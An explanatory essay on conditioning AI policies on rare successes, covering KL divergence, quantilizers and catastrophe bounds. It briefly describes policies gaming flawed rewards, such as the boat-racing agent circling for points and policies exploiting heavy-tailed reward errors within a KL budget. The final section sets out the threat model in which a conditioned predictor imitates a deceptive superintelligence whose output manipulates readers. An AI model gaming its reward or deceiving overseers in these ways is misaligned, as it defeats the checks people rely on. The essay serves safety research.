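# Conditioning a Policy on Successes It Almost Never Achieves

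## Reference policies, success events and conditioning

Success conditioning builds an agent from existing behaviour. The builder starts with an accepted way of doing a task, picks out the occasions when it went well, and makes the new agent behave as the old one did on those occasions. The technique is common in machine learning. Language model developers sample many answers from a model, discard the poor ones and train on the rest, and some robots practise alone and then learn from the attempts that worked. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) treats both as versions of one update rule. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) summarises the rule as "act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded".

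Conditioning on success also interests people who worry about AI safety, because if the old behaviour was harmless, a new agent that only repeats parts of it should be fairly harmless too. This inference is reasonable when the old behaviour succeeded often, but less reliable when success was very rare, because the new agent then repeats only those rare events.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory* is everything that happens in one run of a policy, from the opening situation through each action to the outcome. Suppose a writer writes an essay every morning for a demanding magazine. The writer's habits are the policy, and one morning's work, from the blank page to the editor's verdict, is a trajectory.

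The *reference policy*, or base policy, is the trusted or default behaviour that the builder starts from. For language models, it is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual choice when developers train on human feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such a model already writes fluently, follows instructions and favours reasonable responses. Developers want to keep these qualities while improving the results.

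The *success event* is the set of trajectories that count as achieving the goal, such as those in which the magazine takes the essay. Each trajectory is either in the set or not. The *base success rate*, written *p*, is the probability that the reference policy produces a trajectory in that set. If the magazine takes one essay in ten, *p* is 0.1. If the same writer, with the same habits, aims for an essay that people will still read in a century, *p* might be one in a million. The *success target*, written *q*, is the success probability that the builder requires of the new policy. A target of *q* = 1 means the new policy must succeed every time.

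### Conditioning as filtering

The simplest way to condition on success is to run the reference policy many times, discard the failures, and pick at random from what remains. The *conditioned policy* is the distribution of the remaining outputs. The reference policy produced all of them, so the filter adds nothing new. Best-of-*n* sampling, a related method, draws a fixed number of outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, it too can only return outputs that the base model produced, and whether it finds a rare one depends on that output's probability and the number of draws.

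Filtering takes 1/*p* attempts per success on average. At one attempt each morning, that is ten mornings for the magazine essay and a million mornings, or about 2,700 years, for the one-in-a-million essay.

When the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the result without the wait. Write $\pi_0(\tau)$ for the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the reference policy. Then

$$\pi(\tau \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(\tau)}{P(\text{success})} = \begin{cases} \pi_0(\tau)/p & \text{if } \tau \text{ is a success} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

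So one deletes the failures and divides everything else by *p*. Suppose the writer's mornings come in only four kinds:

| The morning's work | Reference policy | Does the magazine take it? | Conditioned policy (*q* = 1) | Policy for *q* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a competent but flat essay | 0.70 | No | 0 | 0.389 |
| Gives up before finishing | 0.20 | No | 0 | 0.111 |
| Redrafts until the argument works | 0.08 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
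| Copies an obscure old essay, and nobody notices | 0.02 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The base success rate is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and dividing by it gives the fourth column. Each surviving trajectory is now ten times as likely as before. This multiple is its *probability ratio*, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. The ratio is the same for both survivors because the filter depends only on the verdict, which was the same for both. Redrafting therefore remains exactly four times as likely as copying, but copying now happens on one morning in five, up from one in fifty.

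In the last column, the new policy has to succeed only half the time. To do this while otherwise changing as little as possible, it draws from the pile of successes on half of all mornings and from the pile of failures on the other half. Each success becomes five times as likely as before, and each failure becomes less likely.

When an agent acts in an uncertain world, its trajectory includes things it does not control. Perhaps the editor was in a generous mood on some of the mornings when an essay got through. A new writer can imitate what the old one did on those mornings but cannot bring back the mood. Russo warns against confusing actions with luck, because the successes include lucky draws from the environment, and a policy that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck".

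Such a policy can reweight its own choices. In each situation, it multiplies the old probability of an action by the chance of success after that action, then divides by the overall chance of success from that situation. Russo gives an example with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The reference policy plays each machine half the time and wins half the time. Among the wins, 49.5% came from the worse machine and 50.5% from the better one, so the conditioned policy plays them in those proportions. Its win rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005, because almost all of the difference between wins and losses was due to chance.

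Conditioning therefore gives *q* = 1 only where the agent's own choices determine the outcome. Text generation is such a case, at least when success depends only on the finished text. Each action adds a word or part of a word to the text, and the environment adds no randomness, so a model that imitates the successful texts exactly will produce only successful texts.

### Measuring the distance from the reference

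To say how far a new policy has moved, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average log ratio between the new and the reference probabilities, taken over what the new policy does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau) \ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one drifts. For the conditioned writer the two failing rows contribute nothing, because the new policy never visits them, and the sum is

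$$0.80 \ln \frac{0.80}{0.08} + 0.20 \ln \frac{0.20}{0.02} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30.$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The half-way policy in the last column comes out at about 0.51.

A writer who redrafts every morning also succeeds every time and never copies anything. But this writer's divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.08), about 2.53, which is larger than that of the conditioned policy, which plagiarizes one morning in five. The conditioned policy is closer to the reference because it preserves the reference's own mix of good and bad successes. KL divergence measures departure from the reference's habits, regardless of whether those habits are good.

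The direction of the comparison also matters. Averaging over the new policy, as here, heavily penalises doing things that the reference rarely did, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Averaging over the reference would instead penalise abandoning things that it often did, and the conditioned writer would be infinitely far away because it never writes flat essays. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the direction used here "reverse" KL, while Russo calls it "forward".) A policy with finite divergence in the direction used here cannot include any behaviour to which the reference gives probability zero.

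In language-model training, the KL divergence is usually a penalty: the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the model's reward for good responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that without this penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the learned reward model.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* that performs the same operation. It takes a distribution over actions, ranks the actions by how good their results should be on average, and picks at random from the top *n* per cent. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person would be to choose it. The resulting agent would be a compromise between a human and a machine that always picks the top-ranked action.

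Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact form. Sort the actions by score and find the threshold above which the chosen fraction of the distribution lies. Actions above the threshold keep their old probability divided by that fraction, actions below it get zero, and an action sitting right on the threshold gets whatever weight is left over. If the fraction is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the reference. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, it ends up choosing the best action that the reference ever takes. (Carey writes *q* for the fraction kept. In the notation here that fraction is *p*.)

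If success means scoring above the threshold, the fraction kept is the base success rate, and dividing by it is the same step we took when we applied Bayes' rule to the writer's mornings. A quantilizer is therefore a policy conditioned on a success event defined by rank.

Quantilizing differs in use from conditioning on a goal in two ways. First, the quantilizer's owner fixes the fraction and accepts whatever score comes with it, while someone who conditions on a goal fixes the score and accepts whatever *p* comes with it, possibly without knowing what *p* is. An editor who wants the best tenth of the writer's essays sets *p* = 0.1, but an editor who wants an essay for the ages can't choose *p*. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* makes a similar distinction for agents that keep learning from their own attempts. Conditioning on one fixed reward gives something like a satisficer,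 an agent that settles for good enough, while conditioning on a percentile of past rewards gives a quantilizer. Second, Taylor's ranking uses expected results, so a bad gamble that happened to succeed does not move up the list, whereas a filter on actual outcomes keeps it.

### Why not simply maximise

An agent that only maximizes its score has no reason to stay close to a reference policy. The standard worry is that the score leaves out something important. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Carey describes a real and much milder case, in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game got its best score by circling forever to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race.

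*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* uses pictures of cats to illustrate the difference between optimizing for a target and conditioning on it. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as "cat" produces a mass of whiskers, ears and fur. A model trained on ordinary captioned pictures, when asked for one that would carry the caption "cat", produces something that looks like a cat. The hope is that conditioning a policy on success will likewise produce normal-looking behaviour that also meets the target. This is appealing partly because normal behaviour meets requirements nobody wrote down. If the people in the training data never knock over vases, an agent that stays close to their behaviour will rarely do so either, even though the score doesn't account for vases.

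*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a big heap of apples with a single rotten one. A randomly picked apple is very likely fine, and we can know this without inspecting any particular apple. Hard optimisation, however, might pick the rotten one. The argument depends on the pick being close to random, and a strict success condition makes the pick less random.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more recent argument for holding back. It studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined on outcomes, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind tends to cause catastrophe while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Conditioning limits something slightly different, the distance from a reference,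 but it also aims for valuable results without catastrophe.

### Policies that act and predictors that answer

The mathematics used so far to condition an agent also applies to a *predictor*, a generative model that outputs what it estimates to be likely given the observations it is conditioned on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting agents' actions and their consequences from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. An honest predictor can describe a scheme in detail without having a stake in it.

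Conditioning a predictor changes the probabilities it assigns to events, including past ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "back inference" for inferring which hidden states of the world most likely produced an observation. For example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. In another of the paper's examples, the model observes that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little other information about Hubinger, it might infer a return home to family. That explanation no longer fits if the model also has the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, so it might infer an earthquake instead.

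The condition also applies to observations, not directly to facts. One can condition on a camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on the diamond being there, so a screen displaying a diamond in front of the lens would also satisfy the condition.

The writer who imitates successful mornings cannot reproduce luck, such as the editor's good mood. But when a predictor is asked for an essay that the magazine accepted, its prediction can include an editor in a good mood, or a different writer, because it only has to describe a world in which the magazine accepted the essay.

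In practice one system can serve both purposes. A *decision transformer* is a sequence model trained on records of play, such as records of people playing the video game Breakout. When conditioned on a high score, it predicts the next move of a high-scoring player, and if its predictions control the joystick, it plays the game. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* accordingly treats sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as the natural way to build a quantilizer, and notes that keeping a smaller fraction makes the outputs more powerful but less likely under the base distribution.

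None of these definitions requires success to be common. Russo assumes only that its probability is above zero. If the writer's goal changes from the magazine to the essay for the ages, and *p* falls to one in a million, Bayes' rule still applies and makes each successful trajectory a million times as likely as it was. The KL divergence stays modest, but the guarantee against catastrophe weakens in proportion to 1/*p*. The four-to-one mix in the table was for the easy goal. Under the hard one, the successes might be nearly all brilliant redrafts or nearly all thefts with the same *p*, so *p* alone doesn't determine what conditioning on success selects.

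## What a rare target costs and what the safety bound still guarantees

Suppose the builder now wants the essay for the ages, which the reference writer produces one time in a million, and sets a success target *q*. We can use simple algebra to calculate from *p* and *q* how far the new policy has to move from the reference and how much more likely a disaster can become as a result. People who disagree about the dangers of extreme conditioning all accept this algebra.

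### The least divergence that reaches a target

Sort all trajectories into successes and failures. The reference policy puts probability *p* on the successes, and the new policy puts *q* there. The log-sum inequality, a standard fact about positive numbers, says that

$$\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{b_i} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\ln\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i},$$

with equality only when every ratio $a_i/b_i$ is the same. Let the $a_i$ be the new probabilities and the $b_i$ the reference ones. Then the successes contribute at least $q\ln(q/p)$ to the KL divergence, the failures contribute at least $(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, and so

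$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

At *q* = 1 the second term vanishes and the minimum is ln(1/*p*).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, so grouping outcomes together never increases the divergence between two distributions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the inequality for a family of divergences that includes KL. The *q* = 1 case also appears in database research. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) deals with software that assigns probabilities to many possible readings of scanned text. If the database can keep only some of the readings, the log-sum inequality shows that the distribution over them closest to the original in KL is the one that preserves their relative probabilities.

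By the equality condition, the divergence is at its minimum when the probability of every success is multiplied by *q*/*p* and that of every failure by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The half-way writer did this with factors of 5 and 0.56, so its divergence of 0.51 nats is the least possible for that target. The writer who redrafts every morning exceeds the minimum by 0.22 nats by favouring one kind of success.

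A developer who penalises KL instead of fixing *q* gets the same kind of policy. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the developer subtracts β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Raising a one-in-a-million chance to even odds requires β of about 0.072. Mroueh (2025) derives the optimal policy for GRPO, the training method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. There too, the new policy depends on the reference, the pass/fail verdict and some summary statistics of the previous round. Over repeated rounds, the success rate settles at a value above the reference's.

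The minimum applies to any policy, but a policy can be guaranteed to reach it only if it controls the whole trajectory, as a text generator does.

| Base success rate *p* | Success target *q* | Least KL (nats) | Factor on each success, *q*/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 20.7 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 12.1 | 900,000 |
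| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 6.2 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 10,000 |

Each time *p* falls by a factor of a thousand, the KL divergence required for certain success rises by only 6.9 nats. When *p* is one in a million, accepting a 10% failure rate lowers the divergence by 1.7 nats and hardly changes the last column.

I expect the bottom row to surprise readers who use KL as a safety gauge. A policy can make each success ten thousand times as likely with a KL of less than a tenth of a nat.

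 KL averages over what the new policy does, and 99% of the time this policy does almost exactly what the reference did.

### The catastrophe bound

Let *C* be the set of trajectories that end in disaster, whatever harm the builder has in mind, and let *S* and *F* be the successes and failures. Reweighting by constants gives

$$\pi(C) = \frac{q}{p}\,\pi_0(C \cap S) + \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\pi_0(C \cap F) \;\le\; \frac{q}{p}\,\pi_0(C).$$

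The inequality holds because *q* is at least *p*, so *q*/*p* is the larger of the two factors. This is the *catastrophe bound*: a disaster is at most *q*/*p* times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Nobody has to be able to recognise the disaster or write it into the score. The builder needs only an estimate of how often the reference causes it. (The policy must again control the whole trajectory. Where chance intervenes, an agent that conditions afresh after an unlucky turn can multiply some actions by far more than *q*/*p*.)

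Suppose the reference causes a disaster once in a million runs, and the builder requires the new policy to always succeed. If the reference succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, the new risk of disaster is at most 10⁻⁵. With *p* = 10⁻³, it is at most 10⁻³, which may be too high for a serious disaster. With *p* = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1.

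Between the last two cases, the KL divergence only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, while the bound loosens by a factor of 1,000. At *q* = 1 the divergence is the logarithm of the factor in the bound, so adding a fixed amount to the divergence multiplies the permitted risk by a fixed factor. A developer who watches only the KL divergence could easily think the second step is no worse than the first.

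The bound is useful only while *p* stays well above the reference's disaster risk. To keep the risk under one in ten thousand at *p* = 10⁻⁶, the builder needs a reference that causes disaster at most once in ten billion runs. The builder can't practically confirm a rate that low by observing the reference.

A bound that guarantees nothing is still compatible with a safe policy. At *q* = 1 the exact risk is

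$$\pi(C) = \frac{\pi_0(C \cap S)}{p},$$

the reference probability of disaster and success together, divided by *p*. Take *p* = 10⁻⁶ and a reference risk of 10⁻⁶ again. If disasters happen only in failed runs, the conditioned policy never causes one. If disaster and success are independent, the risk stays at one in a million. If the successes and the disasters are the same trajectories, disaster is certain. All three cases have the same *p*, the same KL divergence and the same empty bound.

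The writer's mornings show both extremes. If the disaster is plagiarism, the reference risk is 0.02, and the bound and the exact risk are both 0.20, because all the plagiarized work got past the editor. If the disaster is giving up before finishing, the reference risk is 0.20 and the bound is a useless 2, but the exact risk is zero. The exact risk depends on how often disaster and success occur together, which depends on how successes come about and can't be calculated from *p* and the reference risk.

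### Taylor's theorem and hidden costs

Taylor's theorem about quantilizers extends the bound from all-or-nothing disasters to harms of any size. Let *c*(*a*) be a cost of action *a* that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *p* of the reference distribution multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/*p*, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

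In MIRI's summary, an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most ten times that of the reference. For an agent that picks from the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. The catastrophe bound at *q* = 1 is the case where a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

Taylor also proves that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a better expected score. If the builder knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie and wants the guarantee to hold for every possible cost function, no action's probability ratio can exceed 1/*p*, since that action might carry the entire cost. The agent then does best by raising the top-ranked actions to this cap until it has assigned all its probability, which is what a quantilizer does. To get a higher score, the builder has to accept a weaker guarantee or learn something about the costs.

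The assumption that hidden costs are never negative is substantial. Carey makes it precise by splitting true performance into the explicit score and an implicit reward that the designer left out. Suppose the reference's average implicit reward is at least −*k*. If implicit rewards are never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus *k*/*p*. If they can be as high as some positive number *b*, the guarantee drops by a further *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

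The extra term is needed because hidden benefits may have been masking hidden harms. For example, a reference policy might take 999 actions that each do 1 unit of good for every action that does 999 units of harm. The good and harm cancel on average, so *k* is zero and the policy looks harmless. But if the harmful action scores highest, a quantilizer that keeps only the top thousandth does the harm every time.

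Carey finds that if hidden rewards have a lower bound but no upper bound, either plain imitation or plain optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If they have neither bound, only imitation offers a guarantee. MIRI's summary includes a similar warning about settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The theorem also covers only a single draw. If the writer produces two essays and the builder conditions each one separately at *p* = 0.1, some pairs of outcomes become a hundred times as likely as before. With *n* separate decisions, the factor can reach (1/*p*)ⁿ. For example, an automated trader might buy or sell one share every minute, with a reference policy that chooses by tossing a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. No single decision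 can become more than twice as likely as under the coin, yet a sequence that spells out a harmful program can become 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor's own analysis shows ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Conditioning the whole run at once avoids the compounding, but *p* is then the probability that the whole run succeeds, which may be tiny.

### What a KL budget leaves open

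Developers often limit the KL divergence directly, without conditioning on anything. A limit of 13.8 nats gives far less protection than conditioning at *p* = 10⁻⁶, even though conditioning produces the same KL divergence.

Consider a disaster with reference probability 10⁻⁹. Conditioning at *p* = 10⁻⁶ can raise it to 10⁻³ at most. Under the bare budget, we can find the worst case by putting the disaster in the place of the success in the minimum-KL formula and asking what probability *x* costs 13.8 nats:

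$$x\ln\frac{x}{10^{-9}} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-10^{-9}} = 13.8.$$

The answer is about 0.70. So a policy can stay within the budget and cause the disaster in seven runs out of ten.

KL limits the average log ratio, not the maximum, so a policy can give a few trajectories enormous ratios if it keeps the others small. When a policy conditions fully on success, every trajectory it produces has the same ratio, 1/*p*, so the average log ratio equals the maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës show this for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes both KL and the logarithm of the largest ratio. The divergences generally have different values because they put different weight on large ratios, but for a distribution conditioned on an event, they all equal the negative logarithm of the event's probability.

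Requiring success as well as a low KL helps only if the KL limit is no higher than success requires. For a policy that always succeeds, the divergence from the reference is ln(1/*p*) plus its divergence from the conditioned policy, so the minimum is ln(1/*p*). If the disaster has probability 10⁻³ under the conditioned policy, allowing one nat above that minimum can raise the disaster's probability to about 0.22. The redrafting writer used its extra 0.22 nats to avoid plagiarism, but another policy could use them to plagiarise more.

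A stricter measure is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_\tau \frac{(\pi(\tau)-\pi_0(\tau))^2}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

which squares each change and divides it by the reference probability, so that raising rare behaviour quickly becomes expensive. Russo, who uses it to argue that success conditioning is cautious, compares how far each measure lets a policy raise one rare action of reference probability *d*. Under a fixed chi-squared budget ε, the rare action alone contributes (*x* − *d*)²/*d*, so its new probability *x* can be at most *d* + √(ε*d*), which is of order √*d*. Under a fixed KL budget, merging all the other actions into one gives the two-outcome formula again. For very small *d* the divergence is close to *x* ln(1/*d*), so *x* can reach order 1/ln(1/*d*), which shrinks extremely slowly. With a budget of 1 in each measure, the highest reachable probabilities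 are:

| Reference probability *d* | KL budget of 1 nat | Chi-squared budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.22 | 0.033 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.059 | 0.00003 |

The two budgets are in different units, so only values within the same column are comparable. As the action becomes a million times rarer, its ceiling falls about fourfold under KL and a thousandfold under chi-squared.

Russo's comparison holds the budget fixed, but conditioning on rarer successes uses a larger one. The conditioned policy's chi-squared divergence is 1/*p* − 1, or 999,999 when the success probability *p* is one in a million. If we set each limit to the value that policy reaches, the disaster of reference probability 10⁻⁹ can reach a probability of 0.70 under the KL limit, 0.032 under the chi-squared limit and 0.001 under a cap on the probability ratio. The chi-squared limit is much stricter than the KL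 limit here, but only the cap gives the catastrophe bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes how a trained policy might exploit the gap when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. The policy can then collect a great deal of reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error, while adding very little KL divergence. For example, raising a behaviour's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1 in 100 adds about 0.15 nats. According to the paper, though, it is more likely that the reward and the divergence both keep growing during training. The paper also notes that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A pass/fail verdict is bounded, so every success counts the same, however extreme it is.

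### The cost in samples

A builder who filters should allow for more than the average 1/*p* draws to be confident of getting a success. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) proves that (1/*p*) ln(*N*/δ) draws per success are enough to collect *N* successes with a total failure probability of at most δ. If *p* is one in a million, collecting a thousand successes with 99% confidence means allowing up to 11.5 million draws for each, although the average will be one million.

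The amount of sampling needed and the catastrophe bound both depend on 1/*p*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses the general method of imitating one policy by drawing from a reference and accepting some of the draws. The number of draws that suffices grows in proportion to the largest probability ratio the method allows, which is 1/*p* for the conditioned policy. A builder who uses brute-force filtering and can make a million draws therefore cannot loosen the bound much beyond a millionfold.

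A method that needed less compute would remove this practical limit, but it might also lose the safety guarantee if it only approximated the conditioned policy. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how good such approximations are. They wanted to study rare bad behaviour before a model's release, so "success" in their tests meant things like swearing, mentioning goblins or switching to Chinese. They drew 50 million short responses from a small language model for each of 20 prompts, which gave them true conditional samples to compare the approximations against. The base rates of success on the 21 tasks ranged from about one in ten to one in a hundred thousand.

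No method was faithful while also using little compute. Writing a special prompt or nudging the model's internal activations took little compute, but these methods stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on true successes kept improving and caught up with them after about a million calls, most of which may be needed to find the successes. More elaborate training methods from earlier research generally did no better than this fine-tuning.

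One task asked the model what "get sandbagged" means and conditioned on a swear word in the answer, which happened naturally about once in 18,000 responses. After 3.7 million calls, the fine-tuned model's swearing answers were 4.3 nats from the true conditional distribution. With a selected prompt and 19,000 calls, the gap was 25.2 nats. On geometric average, the fine-tuned model's answers were about 74 times as likely as they should have been, and the prompted model's roughly 90 billion times. Ratios this large mean that the factor of 1/*p* no longer limits what the approximate policy does, though they don't make an answer harmful. The tests used a small model and mostly very short answers. When Xun and colleagues tried longer responses and behaviours that only another language model could judge, every method did worse.

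### A quantilizer as an optimiser with few bits

We can also measure in bits how much selection a rare target involves. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *p* performs about as well as an *optimiser* (an agent that always picks the best option available) whose output is limited to log₂(1/*p*) bits. That limit is about 10 bits at *p* = 10⁻³ and 20 bits at *p* = 10⁻⁶. It equals the KL divergence of the conditioned policy, expressed in bits instead of nats.

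The argument runs in both directions. First, suppose a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies is drawn from the reference distribution. About one in every 1/*p* is in the top fraction *p*, so the first of these probably appears within a small multiple of 1/*p* places. Its position takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to write down, so an optimiser that can output that many bits, plus a few to specify the list, does at least as well as the quantilizer's threshold. Second, consider the best strategy that can be described in *n* bits. If the reference gives short descriptions a reasonable share of its probability, this strategy has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer that keeps a smaller fraction than that will choose this strategy or one at least as good.

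Some critics conclude that quantilizers fail as a safety measure. Researchers had already considered making a powerful AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs, and found the idea unsatisfactory. Twenty bits is only slightly more information than four random letters, but four letters chosen by a very capable optimiser could be enough to point to a dangerous plan, such as a short program to run.

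The equivalence in scores does not extend to the catastrophe bound, which limits harm that the scores don't measure. An optimiser with 20 bits can choose a plan that the reference would almost never have chosen, while a quantilizer at *p* = 10⁻⁶ can make that plan at most a million times as likely as the reference does. The second half of the argument also depends on a reference that favours short descriptions. A reference built from human behaviour might give a short but bizarre program far less than one chance in a million. The unspecified constants matter more for safety than for performance, because ten extra bits may seem negligible in a long program but loosen the bound by another factor of about a thousand.

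## The view that improbable success brings in strange and dangerous causes

Once the catastrophe bound no longer limits the risk, the risk depends on how often success and disaster occur together. Some AI safety researchers expect them to overlap heavily when success is very rare. They argue that if the ordinary ways of reaching a goal almost never work, then whatever did work was probably unusual, and the builder has no particular reason to like it.

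### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the worry with a thought experiment. A fire has trapped an elderly woman in a building. Her child, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in after her but owns an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner connects the pump to a coin and specifies heads, the coin lands heads, because time resets whenever it doesn't. The pump has no mind, and everything it brings about obeys the laws of physics.

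The pump conditions the world on success by discarding the failures, as if one could replay the writer's morning until the magazine accepted the essay. The reference policy is whatever would have happened without the pump.

The owner can't instruct the pump in English, so they identify the mother with a photograph and set the pump to favour histories in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and time almost always resets in histories where the owner presses it, but a burning beam falls on the owner before they can. If the owner had foreseen the explosion and excluded histories in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, the mother would instead have fallen out of a second-storey window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky thinks the owner would never finish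 adding exclusions, since any of the owner's values might turn out to matter, and concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

Some of the danger comes from the sliding scale, which lets the owner give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has 1%, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. A scale based on distance favours an explosion over a firefighter because the explosion carries the mother further. If the wish were simply "outside the building", the pump would preserve the natural odds between the two, which is one reason to take seriously Thomas Kwa's reply that conditioning is more cautious than the story suggests. But if no firefighter can arrive in time, even a pass/fail pump has to rely on causes such as gas leaks and falls from windows, because little else gets her out.

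In the story, the pump breaks before it can produce an outcome that is too unlikely. For very rare targets, this detail matters more than the explosion. Suppose the pump has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking each time it replays events. A one-in-a-million wish then has a 99.9% chance of coming true before the pump breaks, while a one-in-a-trillion wish has only a 0.1% chance. Below a certain probability, what the owner gets depends mostly on how the pump fails and hardly at all on how the wish might have come true. In the story, the failure is harmless.

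In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that MIRI had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He denied this and pointed out that the example isn't about an AI. He had argued in the essay that a full description of human values would be long and complicated, which bears on what a builder has to get a machine to *want*, not on what the machine could know. So the story doesn't support the idea that a capable AI would misunderstand a request. It does apply to a filter, because filtering doesn't use knowledge of what the owner would have preferred unless that knowledge is already in the success event or the reference policy.

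### What a predictor infers from an impressive result

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about predictors, which have to infer what sort of world would produce the observation a user conditions on. Their simplest example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine, because machines could produce such games far more reliably than people could.

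They found a hint of this inference in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022. They had it write an article about the future of AI, and at the end it credited the article to an AI writer. This is weak evidence, because the model answered "Sophia" when they put the question of authorship at the top, and its later training might have inclined it to describe itself as an AI anyway.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a user conditioning the predictor on a full solution to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, appearing within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to solve it that quickly. A deceptive superintelligence may instead have written the "solution" to manipulate whoever reads it, including people who read it through a predictor. They argue that the predictor has to weigh this explanation, though it sounds far-fetched, against a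 genuine solution within a year, which is also very improbable.

This can go wrong even if the predictor isn't a superintelligence and has never seen one in its training data. It only needs to assign some probability to such systems existing, and that probability rises when the user conditions on something people would struggle to produce. Its imitation of a superintelligence would be imperfect but might still be harmful. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should take that person's advice on AI safety, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat.

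Changing the date doesn't obviously help. A later date gives human researchers more time, but it also gives AI developers more time to build the dangerous system. An earlier date makes the human explanation less likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around the problem, conditioning a predictor is safe mainly in worlds where misaligned AI was already unlikely to appear, so it does little to reduce the overall risk.

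### When faking becomes the likeliest explanation

They also propose a rule for how improbable a request can safely be. If an observation is less probable than the existence of a deceptive superintelligence right now, conditioning on it should mostly produce that system's output, because such a system could make the observation occur.

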